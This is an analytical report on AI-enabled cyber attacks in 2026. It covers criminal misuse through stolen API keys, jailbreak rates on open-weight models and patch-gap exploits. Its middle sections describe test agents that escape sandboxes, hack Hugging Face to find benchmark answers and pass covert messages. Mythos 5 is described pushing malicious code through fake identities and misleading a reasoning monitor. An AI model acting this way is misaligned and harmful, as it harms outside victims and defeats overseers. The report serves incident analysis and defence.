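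In the clearest example of the misuse that developers worry about, the hacktivist used Claude to write and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites.

Most of the other break-ins relied on stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws that nobody had patched. According to Anthropic, no operation depended on a technique new to defenders, and the greater danger is the speed and scale that AI adds to every step of an attack. Some intrusions took two or three hours from first access to bulk theft, and single operators handled dozens of victims at once. The reliance on familiar methods partly supports the objection that attackers don't need better exploits, although the models still helped them considerably, mainly by doing labour.

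Anthropic's cases don't fully support its stronger conclusion, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The Russian spies matched public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, an experienced state group. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. One of the two undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another. Only the hacktivist looks much like an amateur made dangerous by AI, and nobody knows what that person could have done without it. Anthropic tries to assess how much speed, scale and depth the model added, but it has no comparison group.

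Outsiders can also learn little from the September report about which safeguards work, because it rarely explains how Anthropic noticed an operation. The Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that the attackers used have safeguards, but the attackers still got some useful help in every confirmed break-in. Anthropic found no attacks by users of Fable or Mythos. This would be expected if the newer classifiers work, but Fable had been public for only about nine weeks of the period, and older models were working well enough for the attackers.

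### Attacks on somebody else's account

An API key is a password that lets a company's software use a model. Several of the attackers stole such keys from Anthropic's customers and used them to run their attacks. The hacktivist worked this way for a month. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

A stolen key saves the attacker money and makes the attack appear to come from the key's owner. This undermines account monitoring, which works best when each account belongs to one person with a recognisable pattern of use. The hacktivist's requests arrived mixed with legitimate ones. If Anthropic suspends a stolen key, it also cuts off the honest customer, and the attacker may have other keys. Anthropic also found groups that steal keys to sell them, and a fraudulent reseller that offered cheap access to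 Claude, secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' credentials.

In one case, access controls kept the Russian-speaking extortionist from using a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. He tried more than a dozen routes to it, including the attacks on AI companies, and all of them failed. Along the way he got an AI vendor's production keys and used them for further attacks, but they gave him access only to models already on sale.

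### Models that broke into Hugging Face

The next group of break-ins involved no malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. The machines were supposed to have no open connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on hard tasks found a way out through an internal service that supplied software packages. They left messages there for one another, and some searched other companies' systems for the test answers.

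One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used two zero-days in its software, ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data, and login details for the company's messaging platform. An unreleased research model did most of this, but instances of GPT-5.6 Sol also reproduced an exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

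This is stronger evidence of ability than the cyber ranges provide, because Hugging Face is a real company with its own security staff and nobody had planted a route for the agents to find. The test also gave the agents a reason to keep looking. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Many agents already had the secret string they needed, but they had read online that the scoring also checked how a model got it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the later attacks couldn't have improved their scores.

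OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. That information didn't reach the people who handled an outage of the package service in early July, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. They rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face detected it and published a notice on 16 July. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led the company to discover that its models were responsible.

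OpenAI has since tested the safeguards it had left out. With ChatGPT's system instructions and surrounding software, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so testing it on the same incident probably overstates how well it works.

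### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

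An outside company had built all the tests involved. Their instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is normal in tests of ability, the cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic describes the following results:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
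- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

The research model decided to stop the attack, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record, it continued the attack in most cases.

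At first Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that everything around them was simulated. By September it had changed its view. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the task history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model in the incident had apparently interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

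Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the checks that Claude Code applies to autonomous work would have blocked two. But a newer monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, Mythos 5's attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real system was at risk. Monitoring that relies on a model's account of its actions therefore has much the same weakness as refusals that rely on a user's account.

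### The British institute's test and its replay

Nine days after Hugging Face's notice appeared, AISI began to have a similar problem while testing seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions, in ten of the 122 runs, that went beyond the test and affected or targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

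In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of 35 (3%). These rates are a weak basis for comparing the two models because the nine runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them.

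AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and deliberately allowed internet access, so no model had to break out of anything. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also implied that the task could not be solved within its limits, but models misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. General network monitoring raised the first alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when it detected data leaving through an anonymity service. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

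The institute later rebuilt the situation as a simulation and replayed it with changes. AISI (2026) found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) describes another variation, in which researchers paused the model just before it submitted the code and warned it of the risks, but it still submitted the code.

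A limitation of this experiment is that the people in the replay really were simulated, so a model that had inferred this would have some reason to ignore a message saying they were real. But Mythos 5 had used similar reasoning in July, when the people were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's conclusion that GitHub, the site where the project's developers share their code, was "genuinely real", yet the model still treated the developers as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's output describes the situation as a simulation. They found similar results in other companies' models, but the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

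In Anthropic's reruns of its own Mythos 5 incident, hints that the target was real made little difference, but the model stopped once the evidence was unambiguous. One statement that a person is real may be too weak to outweigh hours of work that pointed the other way. Anthropic suggests a similar explanation for the British case: the model's notes on its earlier actions may have implied that somebody had already approved what it was doing.

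In Anthropic's simulated version of the Python incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason for the improvement. The newer models may be better trained, or they may recognise tests more often. If test recognition explains most of the change, the lower rate is a poor guide to how they would behave on a real network.

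Other organisations have had such incidents too. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI systems, lists reports from August that a Meta model exploited a flaw in a real company's service during a security test.

Nobody misused a model in any of these cases, and most ordinary customers could not have reproduced the conditions. The cases are relevant to misuse because the developers' filters were off, roughly as they would be for an intruder who had got past them. A criminal in that position couldn't count on the model's help with every request, but Mythos 5's training did little to stop it from attacking strangers once it was absorbed in a task.

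### Counting attacks that few people can see

Individual cases can't show whether attacks are becoming more common, and neither can counts of disclosed flaws. Disclosures of serious flaws rose steeply in the spring of 2026, but defenders produced many of those reports, so the rise is better evidence of more people looking for flaws than of more people attacking. Anthropic describes criminals racing to exploit newly patched flaws, but it gives no average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack, and no figure from before AI for comparison.

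Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber attacks. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to write malware. The 832 bans average fewer than 70 a month, at a company with millions of users. The number of attackers may be different, because one attacker can hold several accounts and an attacker using a stolen key has none. The number of bans also depends on how hard Anthropic looks, so a rise next year could mean more attacks or better detection.

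The accounts a company catches also probably differ from the ones it misses. Suppose 900 careless attackers and 100 skilled ones use a model, and the company detects 80% of the careless and 10% of the skilled (all invented figures). It would ban 730 people, and only 10 of them (1.4%) would be skilled, even though skilled attackers made up 10% of the original group. An analyst who saw only the banned accounts would conclude that skilled attackers hardly used the model. Published case studies make skilled attackers look more common than they are, because companies choose the most striking cases.

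Each company can also see only its own users. Anthropic acknowledges this limit for the 2025 campaign, though it expects attackers to use other leading models in similar ways. If a group plans an attack with one company's model and writes the exploit with another's, both companies may see only fragments that look harmless. If someone runs a model on their own computer, no company can see how they use it.

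Victims can see an attack but usually not the tools behind it. Hugging Face's notice about its intrusion, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent". But as Willison points out, the company didn't know which model was involved. It found out only because OpenAI came forward. Few organisations know as much about AI as Hugging Face. A clinic that finds an intruder in its network would probably not ask whether a person or a model wrote the exploit, and might have no way to find out. Any estimate of the share of breaches that involve AI is therefore likely to omit many cases, and may include some in which investigators mistook ordinary automation for a language model.

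AI's role can be just as hard to determine when systems fail without an intruder. After a series of outages between 12 and 17 November 2026, officials blamed software updates and faults, while some reports blamed organisations for rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. Neither explanation involves an attack, so the outages don't belong in a count of misuse. The explanations are compatible, because a patch is a software update. If the reports are right, some of the damage came from defenders trying to close flaws before anyone could exploit them.

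## Open-weight models and forecasts of how fast the capability will spread

Anthropic could ban the Chinese spies' accounts because their requests had to pass through its servers. Classifiers, log reviews and vetting also depend on users reaching the model through its developer. The developer of an open-weight model has none of these controls over copies running on other people's machines. Several Chinese companies release their best models with open weights.

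### What a developer gives up with the weights

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a model's weights are public, the developer can't monitor all of its users, ban them, repair safeguards on their copies or withdraw the model. Refusal training stays in the weights, but AISI warns that users can often remove the refusals easily by changing the weights.

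Testers have often got help with attacks without modifying the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with a public jailbreak, but it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no stated malicious purpose. A test made up only of openly malicious requests would have made the model look fairly safe.

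Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report getting past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers have seen similar weaknesses in other open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused none of AISI's tasks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

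Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "3T-class", which suggests about three trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill three terabytes, nearly 200 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Many users will therefore pay a hosting company to run the model, and that company could screen their requests, but so far there is little sign that such screening works. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that no provider, including Z.ai, blocked anything while they used GLM-5.3 to develop attacks on web browsers. A criminal could also avoid a hosting company's checks by renting the hardware directly and running the model on it.

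### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The range is wide partly because the lag depends on the task. On AISI's short puzzles, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck there because it lacked a particular security skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has far fewer networks than puzzles.

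CAISI independently judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. But according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Both results could be right if open-weight models are closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, which measures exploitation, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

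Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, showed the same weakness. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 gained full control in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it also finished the whole network in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

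Two later estimates cover the newest models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported results from three new networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. The table lists these estimates together, and the lag in its last row is the time between the two models' releases.

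| Open-weight model | Tester | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | Leading models, on overall ability rather than cyber alone | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Opus 4.5, on short puzzles | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI | Opus 4.6 on puzzles, Opus 4.5 on a network | 4 months; almost 7 |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Barry | Leading closed models, on an index of benchmarks | 6–7 months |
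| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | AISI | Mythos 5, on three networks | 4–5 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro finished one of the three networks in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 finished it in two. These are too few attempts to show which model is better, but enough to make a large gap between them unlikely. Neither finished Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's networks, which GPT-6 Astra had solved in every completed run.

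AISI concludes that the lag between open-weight and frontier models has broadly held since July. Even with a steady lag, open-weight models become more dangerous as the frontier advances. In February, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the frontier model can. If the frontier model can complete tasks that take an expert 20 hours, a model that handles tasks half as long can still carry out a serious attack.

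Open-weight models are also cheaper, which matters to an attacker who plans to retry. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models always solved. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

### Copying a closed model through its answers

A company can narrow the gap by distillation, sending a rival's model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The company's model gains some of the rival model's abilities, even though the rival's weights stay secret.

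Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had done this to their models on a large scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In April, a memo from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign groups of using jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the memo and adds that Google reported an attack on its Gemini model involving 100,000 queries. Spread over 10,000 accounts, that would be ten queries each, which would look like ordinary use.

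On 8 September, the NSA announced a joint warning with the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA (NSA, 2026). The warning names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". China's foreign ministry had dismissed the April accusation as "slander" (4o4-ai, summarising a report by Ars Technica).

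Even if the agencies are right about the copying, it is unclear how much of a model's skill at exploiting flaws came from it. Graphistry's researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment. Similar answers are weak evidence of distillation, though, because models that learn from the same public text can also sound alike.

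The White House has promised to share information about these campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate, and work with them to develop good practices. It is also exploring ways to hold foreign groups accountable, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Lawfare found the commitments underwhelming. They would help a company recognise a campaign that another had already seen, but wouldn't make it much easier to tell a copier's questions from a customer's. Developers also have their own defences. Anthropic, for example, charges for distillation requests that its classifiers refuse.

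The cyber safeguards probably also slow the spread of this capability, because a rival can't train on exploits that the safeguards stop the model from writing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training on another model's outputs) may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits than the American models.

### Checking the warnings of 2026

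On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

In September, less than four months after the forecast, Fasano and colleagues announced that such models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. Whether they were right depends on what counts as Mythos-class. GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, the ability that made Mythos Preview stand out. But Barry's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic also has an interest in the claim, because it makes the April decision to restrict Mythos Preview look wise and a competitor look careless.

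Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test because AISI made the comparison and found that Kimi matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Moonshot released the weights in November, so the first comparable open-weight model arrived about a month before Anthropic's forecast window opened. The prediction of "many" companies is still undecided because at most three qualify so far. OpenAI and Moonshot clearly do, and Z.ai does on Anthropic's reading.

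On 22 June, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a warning titled *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop took this to mean that the abilities of models such as Fable 5 would be broadly available to the public within the year.

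CyberScoop's version has largely come true, since Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, though Kimi K3.1 Pro's hardware requirements limit how widely people can use it. The agencies' own wording is harder to check because they didn't say what would count as a transformation. Almost any rapid progress would fit, so the statement is more useful as advice than as a forecast.

In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Visa, signed an open letter warning of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" before AI made sophisticated attacks widespread, according to The Daily Upside's *Act Now or Pay Later*. The warning gives no length for the window, so its timing can't be proved wrong. The article also cites IBM research that found AI-enabled attacks in 25% of data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, up by more than half from the year before. That supports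 the letter's prediction that such attacks will become more common, but most of those breaches predate the models that prompted the letter, and investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Some of the signatories sell AI or security services and would profit if other companies followed the letter's advice to buy more of both.

Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) took more care to be testable. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, they make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI might happen, whether through computers, biology or chemistry. They also look at which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it. The predictions can be checked only after such an attack has happened. None of the attacks that Anthropic has reported was terrorism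 on that scale, so the predictions remain untested. Even if all nine are correct, they don't establish whether such an attack is likely next year.

### Reasons to expect slower spread

Kratsios made the clearest sceptical forecast in his April memo. He argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last, because American companies would get better at detecting and stopping distillation.

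The Kimi K3 results in July fitted this well. Moonshot's model was strong in general but couldn't take an exploit all the way to full control, as one would expect if it had learned from answers that contained few exploits. But three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same model with much more late-stage training. Moonshot credits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. A developer can do this without a rival's answers if a computer can check the results, and checking whether an exploit works is easy. Kratsios may still be right that copying is a weak foundation, but copying no longer looks necessary. Stopping it would probably slow the spread of the capability but not end it.

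AISI gave a different reason for caution in July, warning that its estimate didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. The doubt was reasonable, since a trend measured over small steps may not hold over a large one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results now suggest that open-weight models can make the jump too, at least on simulated networks.

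The same doubt applies to the next jump. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so if the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model should match it between January and April 2027. If no open-weight model can solve Zero Energy by that summer, the sceptics will have a much stronger case. Training costs could rise beyond what companies are willing to spend on a model they give away, or the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing their strongest models.

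The ability to exploit software flaws can also spread without a matching rise in damage. Ament and colleagues tried to get GLM-5.3 to break into Google's Chrome browser and failed after spending around $100,000 on computing, although they warn that better prompting or a stronger model might succeed. Most of the intrusions that Anthropic reported in 2026 used familiar methods that hardly require a new model.

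### How much time a restricted release buys

The restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of almost five months, counting from the April announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, or seven months if Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first real equivalent.

This overstates what the restriction achieved, because Anthropic could have released the model publicly with strong classifiers, as it did with Fable 5 in June, and that would also have kept out most attackers. But in April Anthropic didn't yet have safeguards it considered good enough, so the realistic alternatives were a restricted release or a riskier public one. The restriction may also have delayed rivals a little by giving them fewer of the model's answers to copy.

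Z.ai tried a much shorter delay, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model in the meantime, and then anyone could download it (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Two weeks is enough to find problems in the model, but open-source maintainers took about that long to patch a single serious flaw.

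To use their head start, defenders have to verify, disclose and patch flaws as well as find them, and Anthropic wrote in June that these later steps had become the bottleneck. By 2 November, two days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported was known to be patched. Most of the others still had no known fix when the head start ended.

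Patching also creates a danger, because attackers can often study a fix to an open-source program before it reaches users. Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this interval, known as the patch gap. Using only information that was public when each version came out, the model compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for an attacker to be able to read files on their computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took the model at most 48 hours, and the fastest took 12.

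The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment, so a beginner couldn't simply have repeated it for $1,000. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but that still leaves time for attacks. If a fix becomes public just after one update and ships in the next, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has about five left to use it. Hospitals and factories usually take much longer than a week to install updates. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. That would help Firefox more than it would help a clinic that installs updates twice a year.

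Some defences don't depend on patches. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, replace software that no longer gets updates, require strong logins and rehearse their response to a break-in. A hospital might own a scanner whose manufacturer stopped issuing updates years ago. It won't get a patch however much warning it has, but a technician could take the scanner off the internet in an afternoon. Measures like this also protect against undiscovered flaws, so they may be the best use of a few months' warning.

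### The case for open-weight models

Open-weight models have advantages for defenders. AISI points out that an organisation can run one without sending any data to the developer, adapt it to a specific task and rely on it not to change. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own computers, which helps them keep sensitive information private, such as a list of a bank's unpatched flaws that a thief could use. They also can't lose a model they have downloaded. Defenders lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June, but no one could have taken away a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.7, which could find the same flaws that had caused the alarm. Vetting programmes also exclude some foreign organisations and independent testers, who can download an open-weight model without asking anyone. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's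 abilities can benefit defenders as well.

However, these advantages come from the same lack of control that makes misuse impossible to stop. Once weights are published, a developer cannot correct a mistake as it could with a hosted model. AISI thinks that changes to training, safeguards, auditing and access could reduce the risk, especially in combination, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

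Rescorla argues for focusing on the damage that misuse does, because sophisticated users can turn to open-weight models anyway. If he is right, strict refusals on closed models mainly stop less skilled attackers, and they also hinder defenders. Refusals are still useful, because there are many unskilled attackers and a four-month delay gives organisations time to prepare. But the argument for blocking a particular request gets weaker once a free model will answer it.

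Defenders also need to trust the model they download. Rescorla warns that a model from an untrusted developer may behave maliciously even on the user's own machine, and wants trustworthy companies to offer open-weight models as well as hosted ones. The strongest open-weight models in these tests all come from Chinese companies, which many Western hospitals and power companies would hesitate to rely on. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks but violate its instructions in other tests. A penetration tester authorized to attack one company's network can't safely use an agent that might ignore the limits of that authorization.
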